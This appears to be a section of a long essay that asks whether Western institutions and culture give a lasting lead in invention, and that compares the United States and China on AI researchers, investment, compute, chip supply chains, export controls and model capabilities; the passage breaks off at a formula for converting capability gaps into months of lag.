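Overall, the evidence now suggests that the gap opened before the steam engine mattered much. This supports explanations based on slow-moving causes such as institutions or attitudes to inquiry, because something was making north-western Europe richer before coal could have done it. But the West was not always ahead. Morris, Needham, and Broadberry and his co-authors used quite different methods, and all of them put China ahead for part of the Middle Ages.

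### Only one industrial revolution

Even if historians agreed on every date, they would have only one case to reason from. In a 1977 article on why England industrialised before France, the British economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued that invention is partly a matter of luck, so the country with the better chance doesn't always come first. England's success therefore doesn't prove that it had the better chance.

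A single case is still some evidence, and a calculation shows roughly how much. Suppose someone finds two views equally likely. On one, the West has a lasting advantage that gives it an 80 percent chance of starting any great technological change. On the other, its chance is 50 percent. Before considering any history, this person should put the West's chance at 65 percent. Learning that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain raises their confidence in the lasting advantage from 50 percent to about 62, and their forecast for the next great change from 65 percent to 68. Other starting assumptions would move the forecast further, but this person's forecast comes almost entirely from what they assumed.

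Adding a second case doesn't help much, because whether the West led it depends on how the West is defined. The other obvious candidate for a change of this size is the invention of farming, which came first in the Middle East. The West led both times by Morris's definition, which goes by descent, but only once if the West means Western Europe and the societies settled from it.

A single case also fits too many explanations. Britain in 1780 had coal, high wages, colonies, a strong parliament, Protestant churches and a navy, and it was an island. Any of these, or most combinations of them, could be why it industrialised first. If the Yangtze delta had industrialised first, historians would now be explaining why that was inevitable, and they could point to its huge internal market and long tradition of printing. Scholars chose their explanations after they knew the result, so fitting Britain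 is a weak test of an explanation. A better test is whether it also accounts for cases that nobody used to construct it.

A stronger version of the historical argument is that leadership tends to last. Morris's tables have a score for every century from 1400 BCE to 2000 CE, and the leading region kept its place in 32 of those 34 intervals. If we knew nothing else, betting on the current leader would be very sensible.

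One of the two exceptions falls between 1700 and 1800. A forecaster in 1700 who had these scores and expected the leading region to start the next great change would have named the East, and would have been wrong about the Industrial Revolution, the case that most resembles a singularity. This weakens the argument, since the rule is the best it has, but the example isn't decisive. The East's lead in 1700 was only about 11 percent, and the income estimates suggest that it may not have been a lead at all.

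On Morris's account, the lead also moved within the West, from northern Italy after 1400 to the United States by 2000. Someone in 1850 who expected the next great change to begin where the last one had would probably have picked Britain, and few people today think a singularity will start there.

Some of the proposed causes of the West's lead, such as being close to the Americas or having mines that needed pumping, no longer matter much. Morris accepts this about his own theory, which is why he expected the West to lose its place. The early lead also helped to create advantages that have lasted, such as rich capital markets and famous universities, and these could well help an American developer today. But anyone can count money, researchers and computers directly, and knowing that Britain built the first steam engines adds very little to those counts.

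Of the proposed explanations for the West's past lead, only those based on institutions and culture identify something the West had in 1780, might still have, and could plausibly use to build an AI system. The historical argument can therefore hold only if one of them is true.

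## Do Western institutions and culture give a lasting advantage in invention?

The British historian Niall Ferguson drew up the most popular list of such causes. In *Civilization* (2011), a book and television series, he argued that from the fifteenth century the West developed six "killer apps" that everyone else lacked: competition, science, the rule of law, modern medicine, consumerism and the work ethic. Other societies can adopt these, just as anyone can download an app, so the list doesn't support a forecast of a lasting lead. Ferguson accepts this, and thinks that the rest of the world has now adopted all six and that Western predominance is ending.

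Other scholars have worked out in more detail how the items on such a list lead to inventions, which the list alone doesn't explain. Some of their mechanisms explain only who grows rich, not who invents things, and some are much easier to copy than others.

### Rival states and a shared audience

In *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, Joel Mokyr (2017), an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, asks why Europeans stopped deferring to Aristotle. He gives much of the credit to Europe's political disunity. Between 1500 and 1700 Europe had many states, constantly at war, so anyone who wanted to suppress an idea needed help from rulers who were busy fighting each other. The Jesuits, for instance, would have liked to suppress Copernican astronomy but couldn't impose their will north of the Alps. A writer in trouble could publish abroad or cross a border, and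 a famous one could often expect a pension. Rulers also competed for scholars. In 1666 the kings of France and Poland both offered posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, so his own Grand Duke made a counter-offer.

Disunity alone would have left each thinker with a small local audience. But Europe's scholars also belonged to the Republic of Letters, an international network whose members judged one another's work. Scholars needed a good reputation in this network to get the good jobs, and they had to publish their discoveries to earn one. Mokyr thinks Europe needed both the disunity and the common audience. He admits that disunity also led to a series of wars that devastated whole regions.

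In *Escape from Rome*, Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world at Stanford, explains why Europe's disunity lasted. Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled much more than 20 percent. He examines seven occasions between the sixth century and Napoleon when a new empire might have formed, and concludes that no small change to events would have produced one. In China, empires kept re-forming, partly because the constant threat of steppe horsemen from one direction favoured a single large defence. Scheidel considers the absence of a second Rome the most important precondition for modern growth. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, highlights his point that dissidents and capital could leave for a rival state, but suspects that he underrates property rights.

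Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, finds Scheidel's argument fairly persuasive but says that nobody knows how much Europe's disunity mattered. He also wants more work on India and the Middle East, because Scheidel mostly compares Europe with China. That contrast may be too sharp. Koyama cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who points out that China was often divided and at war before 1683.

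Rivalry between governments does affect who invents things, but it favoured Europe over China because Europe had many governments and China usually had one. Today, researchers in both places live in a world of rival states. An idea that one government suppresses will probably turn up under another, and engineers in Hangzhou can read whatever Californians publish. The remaining advantage is that many talented people still want to move to the United States, and it will last only while Americans let them in.

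### Open criticism

Members of the Republic of Letters also held that any doctrine was open to attack. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, gives the example of William Harvey, the English doctor who discovered that blood circulates. Europe's medical schools condemned his theory at first but eventually accepted it. Correction could be slow. Chemists took about a century to discard phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, and did so only after Antoine Lavoisier's experiments.

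This mechanism also helps to explain who discovers things first, because a community that can't drop its mistakes will keep building on them. A government can do great damage by taking sides in a scientific dispute, as Stalin's did when it backed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics. But a government that bans discussion of the Tiananmen Square killings has little reason to censor research on training algorithms. Chinese AI researchers publish in the same journals as everyone else, and in September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed account of its R1 model. The leading American developers now keep most of their training methods secret. The West is therefore at most slightly more open about methods than China, and may be less open.

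### Property and constraints on rulers

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, put more weight on the institutions within each state. If a ruler can seize the profits from a new machine, few people will pay to develop it. If established producers can persuade the ruler to keep competitors out, a machine that threatens them may never reach the market. Courts and parliaments that constrain rulers make both abuses harder, so more people find it worth investing.

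Their best-known evidence comes from European colonies. Europeans moved in large numbers to places where disease killed few settlers, and set up institutions there that protected their own property. In places where many settlers died, they set up regimes to extract wealth from the local people. The former colonies where Europeans settled in large numbers are much richer today. Since the death rates of early settlers shouldn't affect modern incomes directly, the three economists attribute the difference to institutions. Critics have disputed the mortality figures.

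The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* (2024) that societies with exploitative institutions and a poor rule of law don't generate growth. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2024) also describes a relationship between institutions and prosperity. This evidence concerns which societies grow rich. Australia, for example, emerged from colonization with good institutions and high incomes, but hardly anyone expects a singularity to begin there. Linking prosperity to invention depends on the argument about incentives, which is plausible, but the colonial data don't test it.

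### Cooperation among strangers

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) that the medieval Western Church broke up Europe's clans by forbidding people to marry their cousins and other relatives. People without a clan had to rely on strangers, so they formed guilds, towns and universities that anyone suitable could join. They came to trust people outside the family and to apply the same rules to everyone, and ideas then spread more widely.

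Henrich and colleagues tested part of this in *Science* in 2019. Populations that had spent longer under the Western Church had weaker kin ties, and their members were more individualistic and trusting of strangers. Diplomats from countries with weaker kin ties also left fewer parking tickets unpaid in New York, where immunity meant they could not be forced to pay. Koyama adds that Jonathan Schulz, one of Henrich's co-authors, has linked the break-up of clans to the rise of representative government.

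Mokyr links European family structure to invention. Because Europeans lived in small nuclear families, a boy who wanted to learn a trade could choose among many masters and wasn't confined to his uncles. Good craftsmen attracted apprentices, and their improvements spread faster. Britain ended up with unusually many skilled workmen who could build and repair complicated machines. Mokyr thinks this is why the Industrial Revolution first took off there, even though Britain never accounted for as much as half of the period's major inventions.

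This is a reasonable account of Europe's early start, though the evidence is mostly correlations. The account gives little reason to expect a Western lead today. China outlawed marriage between first cousins in 1980, and its one-child policy left a generation with few siblings. Chinese technology companies hire graduates from all over the country, much as American ones do.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

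Invention at the frontier does not require a Western inheritance, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan got there without the medieval Church, the Republic of Letters or descent from European settlers. Japanese engineers invented flash memory and the bright blue light-emitting diode, South Korean companies make the most advanced memory chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced processors.

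Their histories fit the argument about property better, though some details don't fit. *China-AI forecasts*, a forum post that was online by May 2024, lists only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong as places that have gone from low to high income in the past 70 years without oil wealth, and predicts that Malaysia will follow. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies when their income per person was about half of China's present level, but both had done much of their catching up under dictators. TSMC was founded in February 1987, a few months before Taiwan lifted martial law, and the government put up nearly half of the initial capital. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at an American chip company.

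So other societies can adopt whatever institutions matter within a generation or two, and can bring in the experience they lack. But the three cases also show that institutions don't explain everything. All three are now rich democracies with secure property and excellent engineers, yet none has produced a developer that competes to build the best frontier models. All three also developed under American military protection and sold heavily to American customers, which China can't expect to do in the same way.

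### What a centralised state can do

People who expect China to lead often see central control as an advantage, because a single authority can direct money, electricity and data to one goal, as the Soviet Union did with aerospace. Critics answer that a single authority can also end the effort. In the early fifteenth century, the Ming dynasty sent enormous fleets as far as Africa, then abandoned the voyages when opinion at court changed. According to Koyama, Scheidel regards the voyages as a textbook case of decision-making by a monopolist.

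The best data on AI come from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether an autocracy's demand for political control could stimulate innovation. The four economists studied 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and 28,023 contracts that public-security agencies, such as local police forces, awarded to AI firms. They combined these with records of 9,267 protests and other episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

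Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest might be more common in booming cities that were buying more technology anyway, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather predicted. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest, since weather that usually brings people onto the streets produced about half as much extra unrest where the police had built up more facial recognition and cameras together.

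The economists then followed each firm before and after its first police contract from an area with recent unrest. Before the contract, these firms released software at the same pace as others. Over the next two years, they released about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, and the firms' chance of starting to export tripled. The contracts don't seem to have hurt firms without them. Police contracts also led to more new software than contracts from other public bodies in the same areas, such as hospitals and schools.

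This is strong evidence that repression can pay for innovation, but the study's measures are limited. The study counts registered products, and Beraja and colleagues say that most are small improvements. The software they used to sort products by customer was right about 72 percent of the time, so the commercial share is approximate. Exports began from a low base, with 176 deals across all the firms. The economists also don't claim that Chinese AI owes its success mainly to repression, and they point out that American military research produced the internet.

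In the working-paper version, Beraja and colleagues set two conditions for autocracy and innovation to reinforce each other. The technology has to strengthen the autocrat, and his demand for it has to stimulate uses beyond his own. Facial recognition meets both, because police files contain many labelled faces that help a firm train its products. Language models meet the conditions less well. Developers train them mostly on public text, code and specially written examples, and a chatbot can embarrass the government that paid for it. An autocrat who wanted an automated AI researcher could buy computers and electricity for it, but the study doesn't show that his spending would produce better research.

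*China-AI forecasts* makes the opposite case. A poor country can grow for decades by moving farmers to cities, saving a lot and copying standard technologies such as steelmaking. Once it runs out of things to copy, it needs new firms that challenge old ones. Elites who live off monopolies or political connections have reason to block the new firms. All 53 rich countries and territories, excluding microstates and those with oil wealth, have legal order and little corruption, and all but Singapore and Hong Kong are democracies. The post concluded that China was very unlikely to mount a meaningful challenge in AI without reforming its legal system.

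A commenter replied that national averages mislead. China's eight main coastal provinces and municipalities have 480 million people and an average income of about 18,000 dollars, close to the threshold for a rich country. The coastal figures look like the better guide, since Chinese developers have mounted a serious challenge without the reforms. But staying close to a leader is partly a form of catching up, so their success doesn't yet refute the argument about the frontier. DeepSeek doesn't fit either side's argument perfectly, because it grew out of a private hedge fund rather than central planning, in a country that supposedly discourages such ventures.

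### What frontier AI needs

A frontier developer must spend billions before anyone knows whether the model will be worth the money. American investors are by far the most willing to take this risk. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private investment in AI during 2024 at about 109 billion dollars in the United States and 9 billion in China, where state funds make up some of the difference. OpenAI announced a 40-billion-dollar round in March 2025. The French developer Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros that September, 1.3 billion of it from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

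Researchers also need to be able to leave and start a rival firm, a smaller-scale version of the escape across borders that Mokyr describes. Californian courts don't enforce clauses that forbid employees to join or found a competitor. People who disagreed with OpenAI's direction founded Anthropic in 2021, and a former OpenAI executive launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. European founders face 27 sets of national company law, and in January 2026 the president of the European Commission was still promising them a single set. Chinese founders can start firms easily enough but have more trouble moving them or selling them abroad. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced an investigation into the sale.

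Immigration has long been the clearest American advantage, but the US government has been weakening it. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China introduced a visa for young science graduates the following month, though offering a visa doesn't ensure that they will want to come.

China is well ahead on electricity. It used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, over twice as much as the United States, and its government can approve new power lines quickly. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres, but state governments and local utilities control much of the permitting process. European companies paid two to three times American prices for electricity in 2024, according to Mario Draghi's report on the EU's competitiveness.

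Institutions therefore seem to help the United States, chiefly through capital and the freedom to leave and compete. But most of these institutions are laws and policies that a government can change within a few years without any change in civilisation, as happened with the visa fee and the Chinese visa.

### Europe as a test

Europe shares the institutions and culture credited with Western invention. It had rival states, the Republic of Letters and the Church's marriage rules long before the United States existed, and it still has independent courts, free universities and secure property. Yet European AI developers trail well behind American ones, so this shared background isn't enough to explain the American lead. Regulation can't be the main reason Europe trails, because American companies were already ahead when the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024.

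Disunity, which helped Europe in 1600, may now hold it back. Koyama notes that the rich city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy eventually lost out because they were too small to bear the fixed costs of defence. Frontier AI also has very high fixed costs, and Europe divides its investors, customers and power grids among many countries. According to Draghi's report, nearly 30 percent of the European start-ups that became worth a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

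A defender of the cultural explanation can answer that these founders are still in the West. On this view, Europe and America are one system, as the Republic of Letters was, and talent goes wherever it can do most. DeepMind's founders, for example, set it up in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. But the same system draws in engineers from India and China, who did not grow up with its cultural inheritance, and they seem to do just as well.

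The defender could also say that Western culture is necessary for leading in AI but isn't sufficient. Even this is hard to believe, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help make frontier chips without Western culture, and frontier AI would have to need something that frontier chips don't. The weaker claim that some Western *institutions* are necessary is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that only the West can have them. It also can't explain why the leading developers are in California and not in Bavaria, since both have those institutions. The explanation has to come from differences between the two places, such as the size of their capital markets and the number of AI researchers who already live there.

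## Where are the researchers, the money and the computing power?

California's advantage over Bavaria reinforces itself, because researchers move to where other researchers and good employers already are, and investors follow them. According to The Next Web (2026), the state attracted $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than three quarters of the American total.

### Why researchers gather in a few places

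Much of what researchers know is never written down. An engineer who has watched a training run fail learns which warning signs matter, and she passes this on over lunch or takes it to her next job. AI developers have made this kind of contact more valuable by publishing less. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Large clusters of AI companies also make it easier to hire specialists and less risky to become one, because someone who loses a job can find another without moving house.

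In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti used the patents of 109,846 American inventors to measure how cluster size affects their output. The ten largest computer science clusters held about 69 percent of the inventors in that field. Inventors produced more patents after moving to a city with more people in their field, and the rise came after the move, so the effect was not only due to rising stars choosing big cities. A cluster 10 percent larger raised an inventor's yearly output by a little under 0.7 percent. At that rate, doubling a cluster adds about 5 percent to each inventor's output, and making it ten times larger adds about 17 percent. In Rochester, New York, the local cluster shrank as Kodak declined, and the productivity of inventors at other companies there fell by about a fifth relative to inventors in other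 cities.

These gains are useful but not enormous, and the evidence for them comes from patents filed before the present AI boom. They help explain why AI research happens in few places, but not why most of those places are American, since Beijing and Hangzhou have large clusters too.

Computing power is also concentrated, because the chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly and work best together on one site with very fast connections. Since August 2024, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware. Few companies can afford such a site, and few power grids can supply one. It doesn't need to be near the researchers, though, and the largest at present, Colossus 2, is in Tennessee.

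### Counting models, money, patents and papers

Stanford's 2026 figures put the United States ahead on some inputs and outputs of research and China ahead on others:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| AI patents granted, 2024 (share of world) | 12% | 74% |
| Citations of AI patents in later patents, 2010–24 (share of world) | 52% | 30% |
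| AI publications, 2024 (share of world) | 7% | 18% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 (share of world) | 13% | 21% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The notable models come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so some count for more than one country. A modest release counts as much as the best model. OpenAI alone had 19 in 2025. On Epoch's updated list, the number of new models fell that year in every major region, including China. The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before, but the 15 comes from the previous edition of Stanford's report, and Epoch keeps adding older models to its list.

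The 23-to-1 gap in investment is the widest in the table, but it exaggerates the American lead because it leaves out the Chinese state. China invests through "guidance funds", pools of public money that buy stakes in favoured industries. Stanford HAI estimates that these funds put 184 billion dollars into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than 8 billion a year. Even if the funds had spent all of it in the last ten of those years and kept up that pace, China's yearly total of private and state investment would be about 31 billion, and the United States would still be ahead by about nine to one. Adding American public money would change little, since Stanford HAI puts it at about 20 billion dollars in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. The comparison also leaves out what big companies in both countries spend from their own profits.

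Patents are the weakest evidence in the table. Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 percent of their applications abroad, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, so most of their inventions have only had to meet Chinese standards. Ten years after publication, 44 percent of Chinese AI patents have not been cited by a later patent, compared with 19 percent of American ones. Still, American applicants often cite Chinese patents, and do so much more than Chinese applicants cite American ones, which suggests that the Chinese patents have some value.

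Highly cited papers are a better measure of good research. In 2021, 64 of the hundred most cited papers had American authors and 33 had Chinese ones, but China has since nearly caught up. Stanford counts Hong Kong separately, and it had 15 of the papers in 2024. Adding them to China's total might already put China ahead, although some also have mainland authors and so are already counted. Including Europe strengthens the West's position, because Europe gets nearly 20 percent of all citations of AI publications. But Europe produced only two notable models in 2025, so strong published research is clearly not enough to produce many notable models.

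Stanford's count covers only English-language publications, and the country is unknown for 39 percent of them. The leading developers' secrecy is a bigger problem. Companies produced 17 of the hundred most cited papers in 2021 and only 6 in 2024, yet they produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025. The counts therefore cover mainly published research, which gives the country that paid for it the smallest advantage because anyone in the world can read it.

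### Where researchers come from and where they go

The best data on researchers' origins come from MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) traced the careers of people with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and counted the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. In the top fifth of researchers, 47 percent had taken that degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Three years earlier, 59 percent had worked in the United States and 11 percent in China. Among the top 2 percent in 2022, the United States kept a larger lead, with 57 percent working there and 12 percent in China.

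China educates many of the researchers who work in America, but it has been keeping more of those it educates. Those who had already settled in America have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. China may need their return less than it used to. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

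Stanford has newer data on migration, but the data exclude China. In 2025, the United States had 220,520 people who write AI papers, file patents or release models, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The United States still gains more of these people than it loses, but the twelve-month average of its net gain fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9.

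A fall in arrivals doesn't shrink the existing pool, so the United States could take many years to lose its lead in numbers. But only a small fraction of those 220,000 people have ever worked on a frontier model, and a few hundred of them moving to another country could matter more than any change in the totals.

### Who has the computers

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch based this on customs records of chip imports, plus the chips that China makes for itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's separate data on who owns the chips and puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured in electrical power.

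An older method is to list the known clusters of AI chips and add up their performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and gave the United States about 75 percent of the total and China 15 percent. The method depends on finding the clusters, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the paper's figures for China as a lower bound because so little information about China's computers is public.

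Customs records can also miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute.) The smuggled chips would be about a third of China's compute, so China would have about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. Stanford puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would make China's share about 12 percent. Epoch's range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would give China between 9 and 17 percent and leave it a distant second in either case.

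A country's best developer can use only part of the country's computing power. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's supply probably goes to work outside frontier labs. A government could therefore help one developer by redirecting a lot of chips to it. This might help China more than the United States, since pooling China's scattered chips could give one Chinese developer a supply closer to that of a leading American one. But those chips come from several makers and work badly as a single machine when they are far apart.

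### The chip supply chain

No country can make the best AI chips alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make nearly every leading AI processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package. Most of the designs are American, and Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute.

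Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical parts of this chain. TSMC supplies the advanced silicon wafers and the packaging, and Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. By the narrow definition, the West designs the chips and builds the most important machine, but Taiwan and South Korea do most of the manufacturing.

TSMC began expanding production in the United States in 2025, but American developers still depend on its Taiwanese factories. A conflict over Taiwan would therefore hurt them badly, and it would hurt China too. In the October 2026 report listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

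### Export controls and rented computers

The United States can restrict sales of Taiwanese-made chips because the factories use American tools and software, and its rules require a licence for certain foreign products that depend on such technology. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. It also controls exports of chip-making machines and, since December 2024, of high-bandwidth memory. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed one sale in 2018 but let the licence expire after American pressure.

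To decide which chips the rules cover, BIS calculates a chip's "total processing power" by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing power is about 15,800, compared with a threshold of 4,800 in the 2023 rules.

Governments can relax these rules as quickly as they impose them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from April 2026, reported that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200, an improved H100, to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

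Chinese companies also got around the controls legally by using chips in other countries over the internet. The controls restricted where chips went but generally allowed this remote use, as Epoch AI noted in April 2026. Data centres in Southeast Asia had been renting out chips since the controls began. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks rented machines could provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Customs figures count those machines in the countries where they stand. If the 2026 estimate is right, a 10 percent share inside China corresponds to about 13 percent in Chinese use.

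On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule to close this route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing power, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, which also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

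A limit of 750 H100s is far too low for training a frontier model, so the rule could take away much of China's compute if BIS enforces it well. But a company could rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, which would be enough to run models for customers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users. That exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

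BIS has struggled with ordinary smuggling too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Huawei's chips

China's other option is to make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. The most powerful Ascend chip, the 950, does arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years ago. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would add less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

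For now, Huawei's main problem is memory. It has been using up high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled and smuggled from abroad. If it had only Chinese memory, Epoch thinks its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and as it does, the slowness of the chips themselves will become the tighter limit. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it has to make fine circuits in repeated steps on older equipment. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

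The Council on Foreign Relations is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that Huawei would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Epoch expects Nvidia to make this year.

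Huawei can compensate for some of its weaknesses by linking 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. If the newest Ascend costs 20,000 dollars, as Epoch assumes, it may also match Nvidia in memory speed per dollar, which matters a lot for running models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

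In August 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a much stronger claim from Huawei, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei has an interest in saying so, and its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is evidence against the claim. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is based partly on satellite images, estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and about what the world's largest AI site had in August 2024.

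Many Chinese developers also still seem to prefer American chips. According to Singh, a former OpenAI researcher claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. This is one person's claim, and some of the chips may have been in rented data centres abroad. If it is right, even the most advanced Chinese models depend on hardware that the United States is trying to keep out of China.

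### China's electricity

China uses more electricity than the United States and has far more to spare. Its reserve margin, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand, has never been below 80 percent, according to The Next Web. American grids usually aim for about 15 percent. The comparison overstates China's advantage, because much of its capacity is solar and wind power that may not be available at the peak. But China also added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. For comparison, all the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

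A country with spare electricity can more easily tolerate inefficient chips. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of power for each H100-equivalent, whereas a server full of real H100s needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. But electricity can't provide compute without chips, so China's electricity advantage will matter most if it solves its chip problem while American developers are short of power. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks this advantage could let China overtake the United States in both compute and frontier AI after 2030, if it learns to build EUV machines by then.

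### What could move, and how fast

Money can move within months, and so can individual researchers if governments let them. A research cluster takes much longer to build because newcomers need experienced people to learn from. China has nevertheless built one that can stay close to the frontier, largely with people it educated itself.

The location of compute can change within two or three years. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, chips installed over the next two years will make up more than nine-tenths of the stock by the end of that period. The American share is therefore safe only while American companies can outspend everyone else and the US government keeps most of the best chips away from China.

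Chipmaking is the hardest input to move. EUV machines, TSMC's factories and Korean memory plants all depend on skills built up over decades, and Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography until after 2030. American power supply will also be slow to grow, because new plants and transmission lines take years to build. If an intelligence explosion happened before 2030, the chip factories would therefore be roughly where they are now, but the United States controls only part of that supply chain and relies on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for the rest.

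## How far ahead are American models, and how is that measured?

American developers have used their advantage in chips to build better models. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Estimates of how far behind the best Chinese models were in 2026 range from almost nothing to ten months, mostly because the estimates measure different things.

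### Points and months

Researchers can state the gap between two models as the difference in their scores on the same date or as a lag, which is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. A lag is easier to grasp than a number of points, and it lets people compare results from different tests. But it also depends on how fast the leader improves. If American models started improving twice as fast and Chinese models stayed the same number of points behind, the lag would halve.

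On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024 (Epoch AI now puts it at 14), which gives a simple conversion:

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in points ÷ 15

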